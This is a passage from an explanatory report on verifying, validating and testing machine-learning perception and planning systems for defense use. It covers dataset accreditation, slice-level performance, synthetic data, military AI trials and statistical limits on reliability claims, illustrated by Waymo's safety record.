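The Department of Defense divides the examination of a dataset into verification, validation and accreditation. Verification asks whether the data are suitable for training and testing any model of this kind. Validation asks whether they suit the mission. The main checks look like this for the patrol boat:

| | Verification | Validation | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
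| Labels | Accurate | Include everything that matters to the mission | A buoy labeled as a canoe; no label for kayaks |
| Quantity | Enough to train the model | Enough to cover the conditions of the mission | Too few craft of any kind; no images in fog |
| Statistics | Free of poisoning and unwanted bias | In the same proportions as real inputs | Planted images of one hull; 10% night traffic where the harbor has 30% |
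| Legal limits | Not applicable | Privacy, secrecy and ownership settled | Recognizable faces on deck |

CSIAC (2025), a defense information center, presented the department's guidebook in a webinar. The center linked verification to cleaning, transforming and normalizing the data, and validation to sampling and partitioning them.

Accreditation specifies which uses of the data an authority will accept. The department wants evaluators to consider which other tests and missions the dataset could serve, and what would happen if somebody used it outside those limits. Performance might fall gradually or collapse suddenly at the edge of the accredited conditions. For example, an authority might accept the patrol boat's dataset for measuring daytime miss rates in one harbor, but require more evidence before anyone used it for night work or for a boat with different cameras.

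The legal basis is Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, the department's policy on simulations, which also covers associated data and requires verification and validation throughout their lives. The record must include at least the version examined, the people responsible, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results and limitations, and the accreditation decision. The instruction leaves the procedures to the military services and agencies, and it sets no minimum number of images or maximum number of label errors.

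In February 2025 the department acknowledged that no official guidance existed on how to meet these requirements for machine-learning data. As of December 2026, none appears to be public. The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers models and simulations for operational testing, but it predates that statement. The Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name) lists no new announcements on its *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page, which belongs to the office behind the guidebook. Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), issued in May, is a mandatory instruction, but it comes from one Air Force command and covers governance, a wider subject than accrediting a dataset.

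Practice also seems unsettled. At a conference in February 2026, Srini Iyer of the contractor Leidos said that the department and researchers were still refining how to validate AI systems at scale, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026). For now, a program like the patrol boat has to propose its own criteria. It would do well to get the accrediting authority's agreement before collection starts, because a gap found later, such as missing winter images, can take months to fill.

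### Measuring completeness and representativeness

The MLEAP Consortium found no method that could measure a dataset's completeness by itself. It reviewed more than 80 references, tried the most promising methods on small public datasets, and then applied some of them to aviation data. An absolute measure of completeness would require knowing the full range and distribution of what happens in service, which is usually unknown.

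The simplest formula for completeness is

C = 1 − T / N

where N is the number of records and T is the number with at least one missing field. If 50 of the patrol boat's 1,000 records lack a sea state, C is 95%. The formula detects gaps in the records the developers have. It can't detect situations that they never recorded, so a dataset filmed entirely in July could score 100%.

A more useful method counts the examples of each combination of conditions and lists the combinations with too few. The consortium applied it to recordings of air traffic control speech, with the speaker's gender, role and accent as the conditions. The scarcest pairs included women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. The method also showed that many recordings had no role listed for the speaker, which limited what could be concluded about roles. Testers can use such gaps to decide where to check the model's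 performance, though a gap doesn't prove that the model performs badly there.

The patrol boat's eight factors have 6,561 combinations, far too many to collect data for, but covering every pair of factors is manageable. Eight factors form 28 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, which makes 252. Two of these are impossible because there is no sun glare at night. Developers could require at least 30 separate encounters for each of the other 250, and each encounter counts toward 28 of them. A dataset could meet this requirement without including a canoe at night in fog, so engineers should also require any three-factor combination that they consider dangerous.

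Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need such records. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, so analysts can plot each image as a point on a two-axis chart. Dense areas show well-covered kinds of image, and sparse areas may show gaps. In the consortium's plot, most dents formed one continuous region, while the lightning strikes formed a small cluster and a wide, sparse scatter. PCA alone couldn't show whether this meant that a few samples were odd or that the dataset covered a large region very poorly.

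When the consortium plotted the data again with the altered copies included, the sparse region had filled in, which it took as a sign of better completeness. The fuller chart is weak evidence of wider coverage, because copies of a few dozen photographs contain no new aircraft or lightning strikes. The copies also sharply changed the pattern of the dents, which suggested that the data had become less representative.

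Another method measures the entropy of each image, roughly how varied its pixel values are. The average was about 7 bits, close to the maximum of 8 for an ordinary grayscale image, which has only 256 shades. The consortium instead compared the average with a theoretical maximum of 19.6 bits for an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels, and concluded that the images were simple, as one would expect of small marks on a plain fuselage. That comparison is doubtful because the 19.6 figure assumes that every pixel could have a different value. Entropy can still pick out blank or nearly blank images.

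Some methods use the trained model to assess the dataset. Neuron coverage measures how much of a network becomes active when it processes the data, since inactive parts may point to situations the data don't include. The result depends heavily on the threshold for "active", so the consortium compared several. It saw signs that the network had learned a robust representation and that the data were reasonably representative. However, it used the test set with three lightning-strike images, which are too few to support either conclusion.

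The consortium judged the whole field immature and recommended combining several methods, some before training and some after, with experts to interpret the results. For the patrol boat, the count of conditions should be given the most weight, because it relates directly to the operating domain. PCA and entropy are quick ways to detect problems, but good results from them don't show that the dataset is adequate.

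### Synthetic data

Developers can fill gaps in a dataset with synthetic data. A simulator can produce an image of a canoe in fog at night in seconds, and the label is correct because the simulator created the scene. Other techniques blend real images or have a second model generate new ones. Synthetic data are tempting for defense work, where real data may be secret or dangerous to collect. Iyer complained that pilot projects often rely on synthetic data that don't represent the real world.

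The Department of Defense suggests comparing real and synthetic images statistically. Analysts run principal component analysis (PCA) on each set separately. If the results differ greatly, the generator probably has a flaw. If they are similar, the generator may still have one, because many bad generators would also pass this test.

PCA can miss flaws in simulated images, partly because it follows the largest variations in an image and the object of interest may be tiny. A canoe that measures 20 by 10 pixels takes up about 0.01% of a high-definition frame, so the sky and water will dominate the analysis. If the simulator draws every canoe with a perfectly sharp outline, PCA would hardly register this, but the model could learn that a sharp outline means a craft, and then miss real canoes, whose edges blur into the water.

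There is also a more basic reason. If x is an image and y its correct label, then

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Comparing images only tests how often each kind of image occurs, P(x), but the model has to learn which label goes with which image, P(y | x). For example, every dark shape on the water might be a boat in the simulator, while half of them are floating logs in the real harbor. The two sets of images could match in every statistic and still lead a model to learn different labels for the same shapes. Developers seldom know in advance which relationships in the data a model will use, so they can't simply check the important ones.

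The department therefore advises developers to check during training whether performance on real and synthetic inputs diverges. They can also use explanation tools to see whether the model relies on the same features in both. As well as the data, the authority may have to accredit the simulator for this use. The strongest evidence is still a test on real images not used in training.

*LARD – Landing Approach Runway Detection* (Ducoffe et al., 2023) describes a dataset for systems that find a runway through an aircraft's forward camera. The dataset has more than 14,000 synthetic training images, made from Google Earth views along an approach path. Software computes their labels from the known positions of the runway's corners. The dataset also includes about 1,800 hand-labeled frames from real landing videos, so developers can check whether a model trained on the synthetic images works on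 real ones. Google Earth mostly shows clear daylight, so the synthetic images can't support a guarantee that includes night or fog.

Validation is harder for images taken in space, because few photographs from orbit come with an exact record of the target's position and orientation. For SPEED+ (2022), Park and colleagues generated about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite for training. They then photographed a model of it 9,531 times in a laboratory at Stanford, where robots held the camera and the model in precisely known positions. In 6,740 of the photographs, diffuse light panels imitated light reflected from the Earth, and in 2,791 a bright lamp imitated direct sunlight. Networks trained only on the synthetic images estimated the satellite's position and orientation much less accurately in the photographs, even though the satellite had the same shape in both. The photographs are also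 a substitute for images from orbit, so engineers who rely on them have to show that the painted model under the lamps looks like a real spacecraft in space.

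## Why good average scores hide uneven performance

The patrol boat's perception model can meet its 3% limit on a sound, well-labeled test set and still miss one craft in five whenever conditions are bad. The test result is an average over slices, which are subsets of cases that share a condition, such as night or heavy seas. If slice s makes up a share w(s) of all cases and the model gets a fraction e(s) of that slice wrong, then

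average error = Σ w(s) · e(s)

Suppose 90% of the craft approaching a harbor are easy to see and the model misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard to see and it misses 20%. Its overall miss rate is only 2.9%. Dense fog, low light, rain and reflections off the water all cause missed detections, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), and network layers that shrink the image can erase a small object altogether.

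The average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, so the model passes, but six more hard craft in every thousand would push the rate over the limit. In a foggy month when 60% of the craft are hard, the miss rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.4%. If smugglers come only in hard conditions, the model will miss 20% of them.

A second model that missed 3.1% of craft in every slice would fail the same test, but in the foggy month it would miss only a quarter as many craft as the model that passed.

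Since the shares add up to 1, the average can't exceed the error rate of the worst slice. A limit on the worst slice's error rate therefore also limits the average for any mix of those slices, whoever chooses the mix. Researchers who study this problem often report the worst group's accuracy and a mean that gives every group equal weight, alongside the ordinary average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports all three. For the boat, the worst group's miss rate is 20%, and the equal-weight mean miss rate is 10.5%.

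### Why error rates differ between slices

Training reduces the average penalty over all the training images, so rare cases have little influence on it. If every error carries the same penalty, an adjustment that corrects errors on 10 images of canoes at night but causes errors on 11 images of motorboats by day makes the average worse, so training moves away from it. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which describes a method for explaining systematic errors, traces a systematic error on a set of celebrity photographs to the rarity of one group. Men with blond hair and without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the samples, while women with the same features made up about 22%.

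Training data that covers more conditions can worsen performance on the cases it still leaves out. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. When all the training images were taken at a downward angle of 15 degrees, the networks identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly at 60 degrees. Shaya then included training images at 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 types, keeping the total number of images the same. Accuracy at 60 degrees rose to 68.6% for those 30 types but fell to 9.0% for the other ten. If every type counts equally, average accuracy still rose to about 54%. The networks labeled 89.5% of the images of the ten neglected types as one of the other 30, perhaps because they had learned to associate the steep angle itself with those 30 types.

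A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't necessarily connected to it. The backgrounds in the older MSTAR radar images are a known example, and Shaya found the same problem in ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger collection. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In a second experiment, networks trained on radar images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on the training scenes but only 22.8% on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Networks shown only the vehicle scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background was lowering accuracy there. But most of the loss remained, so the background can't be the whole explanation.

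The patrol boat's model might use wakes as a shortcut for detecting other craft. A moving craft can leave a wake that is larger and easier to detect than its hull, as *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) points out. A model that relies on wakes will do well on fast motorboats and badly on a drifting canoe, which has no wake. If most of the craft in the test set are moving, the average score will barely reflect the poor performance on drifting ones.

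Shortcuts built into the data should appear each time developers train on it, but other weaknesses vary from one training run to the next. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other random choices in training. On the standard test of everyday photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard photographs gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

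This is called underspecification. The training data and the test score don't contain enough information to determine a single model, so which one training produces is partly chance. If the developers retrain the boat's model to fix a small fault, the new version may have the same average score but do poorly on different slices, so testers must repeat the tests on each slice. A good result in one unfamiliar condition may also be luck, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns, and doesn't guarantee a good result in the next.

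Errors can also have a heavy tail, which means that very large errors are much more common than the usual small ones would suggest. Suppose the boat's camera takes one image a second and the model misses a craft in 20% of images. If these misses were independent, the model would miss a craft for 10 seconds in a row about once in 10 million encounters. But suppose one craft in 100 is a type the model never recognizes. Delays of 10 seconds would then happen in 1% of encounters, and so would delays of 40 seconds, which are long enough to let an intruder through. If each unrecognized craft went unseen for 40 seconds and the rest were detected as before, the average delay would still be only about 0.65 seconds.

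Accidents provide some evidence of such delays. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, an article by Browne, Harp and colleagues in a US Air Force journal, cites a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the road. The truck had been visible to the human eye for five seconds, but the car's vision system didn't track it consistently, and the car never braked or steered. One crash can't show how often such delays occur, but it does show that a camera system can fail for seconds at a time, which a miss rate per image wouldn't reveal.

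### Slices that nobody has named

Medical datasets often have one label for a disease that takes several visibly different forms. A model may handle some forms much worse than others, but records this coarse don't separate the forms so that they can be scored individually. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

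It tested three ways of finding such subsets, and each could be adapted to the patrol boat. Experts can add finer labels in advance, such as whether a canoe is wooden or plastic. They can also look for what the images the model missed have in common. Or software can group similar images and report the groups with many errors, without anyone having to guess the cause.

The automatic method usually groups images by the network's internal representation of them. But training makes a network ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this conflicts with using the network's representation to find hidden problems. For instance, if a slight change in the camera's sharpening filter causes misses, the affected images may be scattered among the others and never form a group.

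*GH-ESD* (2025), by researchers at Apple, instead starts by having a language model propose ways a detector might fail, such as overlooking partly hidden objects. A second model finds the objects that fit each description, and a statistical check shows whether the detector makes more errors on those objects. The results are easier to act on than an unlabeled group of images, but the method can confirm only failures that the language model proposes.

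Any such search also turns up false leads. If testers check the boat's 250 possible pairs of conditions, and each pair has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, about 12 will look bad even when nothing is wrong. Testers need fresh images to confirm a suspected weakness, and rare slices seldom have enough. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model has no weak slices.

### A failure in 2021 and the evidence since

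The best-known military example dates from late 2021, when Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognizer that worked well under ideal conditions. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. It was right about 25% of the time on the new data, but its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

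Simpson didn't say how many images there were, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case doesn't show which change was responsible. Shaya's experiments isolate the effect of angle on modern networks. With the same amount of training data each time, accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the training angles, but averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The networks had only 230 training images per vehicle type, and a larger set might have helped.

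Mission-planning software can also perform unevenly. In the summer of 2025 the Air Force held DASH-2, a two-week trial in Las Vegas in which seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. The tools produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the tools' plans would not have worked, and the faults were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped run the program, gave the example of a plan that chooses a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The same plan could work well in clear weather, so a score from mostly clear scenarios would hide the fault.

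The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. This doesn't contradict Claude. If a single change could remove two-thirds of the errors, they probably had a common cause, as they would if the software performed poorly on one subset of cases.

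The tools did much better in the next trial, DASH-3. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a release from the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48% of those made by human staff. However, the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields. The 97% is therefore only weak evidence about the cloud problem from DASH-2, although it is good evidence about planning in general.

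Recent vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, still perform unevenly. On a set of driving scenes in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), the strongest models had an overall accuracy of about 76 to 78%, but accuracy varied substantially with the weather, and models with similar overall scores could use quite different strategies. All of them did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, so testing only the conditions that people expect to be hard can miss weaknesses. *ObsDriveBench* (2026), which uses camera, lidar and radar data from real fog, rain, snow and darkness, found that existing models consistently got worse in such conditions.

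Many driving studies use fairly small models. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, covers only models with up to 10 billion parameters, because a vehicle needs fast answers from limited hardware. The largest models may well perform more evenly, but a patrol boat that had to run its model on board would face the same limits as a car.

### From uneven performance to a failed guarantee

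The argument that unevenness defeats guarantees has four premises:

1. A guarantee about an average error rate assumes a particular mix of slices.
2. Error rates differ widely between slices.
3. The mix in service will differ from the mix in the test, either by chance or because an opponent chooses it.
4. Developers can't list all the slices in which the error rate is high.

It follows that a good average in testing doesn't guarantee a good average in service.

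The first premise is simple arithmetic. The experiments above strongly support the second, but the size of the differences matters. If the boat's miss rate ranged only from 2% to 3%, no mix could break the limit. The third premise, a distribution shift, depends on the job. A shift is doubtful for a camera that watches one lock gate in all seasons and nearly certain for a weapon.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. If the navy knew every weak slice, it could measure the error rate on each and set a limit on the worst, and the guarantee would then hold for any mix of slices. But slices can be divided into smaller and smaller ones. Night images include images of canoes at night, and some of those show canoes near the docks. The smallest slice is a single image, which a trained model always gets either right or wrong, so any imperfect model has some slice with a 100% error rate.

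A guarantee that limits how badly a system does on its worst slice of conditions makes sense only if the slices are listed. A reasonable list would include conditions that weather or an opponent can repeatedly produce. For example, smugglers can choose to come by canoe on a foggy night, but not the exact pattern of waves behind the canoe. The argument doesn't rule out such a guarantee, or one about average performance when the mix of conditions really is fixed.

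### Narrowing the domain, training for the worst slice, and abstaining

The navy could narrow the patrol boat's operating domain to easy conditions, where its miss rate is 1% and even a large change in traffic may do little harm. Narrow uses are also easier to supervise. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programs, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that when a use is narrow, people can judge fairly well what the results should look like and check the machine's work.

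This approach works for conditions that the boat can measure, such as visibility. It doesn't help with kayaks that the labelers left out, because the boat misses those on clear days too. Smugglers can also still come in fog, so the navy will need a crewed boat or a radar station to watch for them.

Developers could instead train for the worst slice. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average penalty. Worst-slice training looks for those that give the lowest value of

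max over s of L(s)

where L(s) is the average penalty in slice s. In the standard method, called GroupDRO, software measures the penalty in each slice during training, gives more weight to the slices where it is highest, and continues. Suppose this cuts the boat's misses in hard cases from 20% to 8% but raises those in easy cases from 1% to 2%. The average falls slightly, from 2.9% to 2.6%. In the foggy month it falls from 12.4% to 5.6%, and against smugglers who choose the conditions it falls from 20% to 8%. That would be a big improvement, though still not enough for a 3% limit on hard cases.

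GroupDRO needs to know which slice each training image belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that methods of this kind generally assume this information or a substitute is available, and that medical records often lack it. Some variants need less of it because they give extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. In the boat's data, some of those examples would be buoys that labelers marked as canoes, so the second model's training would put extra weight on labeling errors.

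There is some evidence that targeted training helps. ObsDriveBench reports that further training on bad-weather scenes improved a model's results on all three abilities tested. But when data are limited, training for some conditions can worsen performance in others. In Shaya's experiments, networks trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but those trained on the same number of images spread over 15, 30 and 60 degrees scored 66.6%. No training method can help a model detect a canoe that fog completely hides from the camera.

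The model could also abstain, giving no answer in doubtful cases and passing them to a person. If the boat referred three-quarters of the craft it would otherwise miss in hard conditions, and the crew on shore identified all of them, the miss rate there would drop from 20% to 5%. The average would be 1.4% in the usual mix and 3.4% in the foggy month. These figures don't include the extra work for the crew, who would also receive many craft that the model would have found by itself, most of them in fog, when the crew can't see much either.

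Abstaining poses a further problem for detectors. A detector that misses a canoe reports nothing, so there is no detection to flag as uncertain. To abstain, it would have to flag the whole scene as too poor to rely on.

Abstaining also requires a measure of confidence that stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The Air Force's recognizer in 2021 had 90% confidence when it was mostly wrong, so abstaining on low-confidence cases would have prevented few of its errors. D'Amour and colleagues found a related problem when they compared two models for detecting eye disease that differed only in random seed. On four familiar types of camera, the models were almost equally well calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies about as closely. On a fifth type, which was not in the training data, their calibration differed markedly. Testers who checked calibration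 only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Shaya suggests a rule that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A radar operator knows the angle of each image, so software can compare it with the angles in the training images for each vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The patrol boat could do the same with a visibility sensor and a light meter. Like a narrower domain, this rule covers only the conditions that someone thought to measure. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs may catch some of the others.

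### The dispute over combat aircraft

In the summer of 2025, Browne and three colleagues applied the case against guarantees to the Air Force's plan for uncrewed fighters. All four are Air Force officers, and several trained as test pilots. They consider the plan unrealistic in the near term for three reasons.

The first is perception. Pilots have to piece together a picture from sensors that may show friendly aircraft as hostile or display tracks where there is no aircraft. Well-known demonstrations did not include this task. In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but it had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, speed and direction. In later flights with the experimental X-62, the opponent continuously transmitted high-quality data about itself.

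Their second reason is the lack of data. The last two documented American air-to-air kills of crewed fighters took place in 1999 and 2017, and simulations include only what their designers know about. The third is that opponents can cause failures deliberately. The article cites radar experiments in which imperceptible changes made recognition systems misclassify military vehicles up to 64% of the time, and a test in which Marines got past a surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box or turning somersaults.

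The officers don't think human supervision solves this. By late 2024 the Air Force planned to keep its drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, under the control of a pilot in a nearby fighter. Controlling the drones adds to the pilot's workload, fails if an enemy jams the link, and makes the pilot's aircraft a more valuable target. The officers recommend buying only enough drones for experiments until the technology has been shown to work in realistic combat scenarios.

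The Air Force has since moved faster than that. It awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In July one of the drones fired a missile, and a second type followed later in the year (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). An F-22 also took tactical control of a drone in flight during a test (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

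These trials support the reply to skeptics that the drones don't have to do everything a fighter pilot does. In DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon, and that the aircraft carries out the firing sequence within limits the pilot sets. A guarantee for that sequence is much easier to support than one for an aircraft that must find and identify its own targets. The comparison with cars has also weakened since Browne and colleagues wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week.

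The reply rebuts the claim that these barriers are close to insurmountable, since the article's evidence is mostly failures by particular systems. It answers the worry about perception less well. Both missiles were fired at digital targets, so neither drone had to pick out a real aircraft that was trying to hide. Waymo's passengers and other drivers mostly aren't trying to deceive its cars. To test the officers' main objection, the Air Force would need trials in which real aircraft jam the link, use decoys and don't transmit their position.

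## What statistical testing can guarantee

Trials against jamming and decoys, or with chartered canoes on foggy nights, are expensive. Before paying for them, testers need to know how many would be enough.

### Trials without a miss

Suppose the patrol boat's perception model misses a fraction p of small craft, and each trial is an independent draw from the traffic the boat will meet. The model detects one craft with probability 1 − p, and n craft in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a claim at confidence C, a model that only just breaks the limit should pass with probability 1 − C at most. Testers therefore solve

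(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

for n, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that the model misses at most 3% of craft, testers need to test it on 99 craft (ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 ≈ 98.4, rounded up), and it must detect all of them. At the same confidence, a small limit p on the miss rate requires about 3/p craft.

The test is short, but it rejects many good models. One that really misses only 1% of craft would get through 99 trials without a miss just 37% of the time. Testers can be fairer to it by allowing a few misses and running more trials:

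| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 37% |
| 1 | 157 | 53% |
| 3 | 257 | 74% |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 99 trials, see one miss and then extend the test to 157, a model with a 3% miss rate has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%. If the developers retrain the model after a miss, the count restarts because the earlier trials tested a different model.

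A pass limits only the average miss rate over the mix of traffic in the trials. To show a 3% limit with 95% confidence in each of the boat's 6,561 conditions, testers would need 99 trials per condition, or 649,539 in all. At half an hour each, these would take 37 years of round-the-clock testing. The confidence would still apply only to each condition separately, so a model that missed slightly more than 3% everywhere would pass in about 328 conditions by luck. To be 95% confident that no condition with a miss rate above 3% had passed, testers would need 387 trials in each, or about 2.5 million. Testing a short list of important slices is much more practical. Ten slices would take 990 trials, or 1,740 for 95% confidence about all ten together.

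### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For that limit, the formula gives about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take a single machine 342,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argues that no statistical method avoids the impractically long tests needed to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about conventional software, but most of their argument doesn't depend on how the software was made. They start with a life test, in which engineers run copies of a system and wait for one to fail. If the system fails once in a billion 10-hour missions, ten copies would run for an average of about 114,000 years before the first failure. Ten thousand copies would still take 114 years, and projects can rarely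 afford more than ten.

Engineers might hope to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts that they can test. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, and a voter takes the majority answer. Each version fails once in a million runs, which testers can check fairly quickly. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail in the same run about three times per trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 93 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of a system failure in any one hour could be from zero to about 1%.

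Programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Seeing no joint failures in testing is only weak evidence that the versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably see none. They might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. The same problem arises if the patrol boat carries two networks trained on the same images, because both may miss the same canoes.

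Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could test for an extremely low failure rate in a little over a year. However, flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing can't go much faster than real operation. Testers also need time to check whether each answer is right.

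Their argument concerns failure rates below one in 10 million hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defense research laboratory, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood is more skeptical in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* but reaches a similar position, that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. These views are compatible, since the patrol boat's 3% limit is well within the range that testing can verify and a one-in-a-billion limit on collisions is well outside it.

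### What Waymo's mileage shows

Road deaths fall between those extremes. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, applies the formula for failure-free tests to this rate. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

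The mileage required for a test with no fatal crashes is a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will eventually be involved in one. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. That would take 100 cars about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars.

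Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million the failure-free test requires, but the test doesn't apply because the cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. That September a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Arizona, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Neither account blames the Waymo, but the human death rate counts crashes regardless of fault.

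If these were the only two deaths, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that Waymo's rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure of 1.09. Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total, with no third death, to bring that limit below the human figure. The comparison is rough and somewhat biased against Waymo, because it counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the national rate counts each death once against the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

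The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to compare their rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, if the human figure is right.

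*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by an insurance industry research group, checked part of this record, covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there.

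The size of the reduction depends a good deal on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts its benchmark upward for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports for the wider urban area without these adjustments. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than its own benchmark and 76% lower than that of Teoh and colleagues, although the two studies cover different periods.

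The record therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on surface streets in these cities. It doesn't support the same claim for freeways or snow, because Waymo's cars drove few of those miles in either. It also doesn't guarantee that the next software release will be as safe, because Waymo pools the results of many releases, including some that it later recalled. Teoh and colleagues add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a system safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. About half of the Waymos in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

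Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, so it doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. Armed forces can't build a comparable record for a weapon in peacetime, because their opponents don't take part in the trials.

### Generalization bounds

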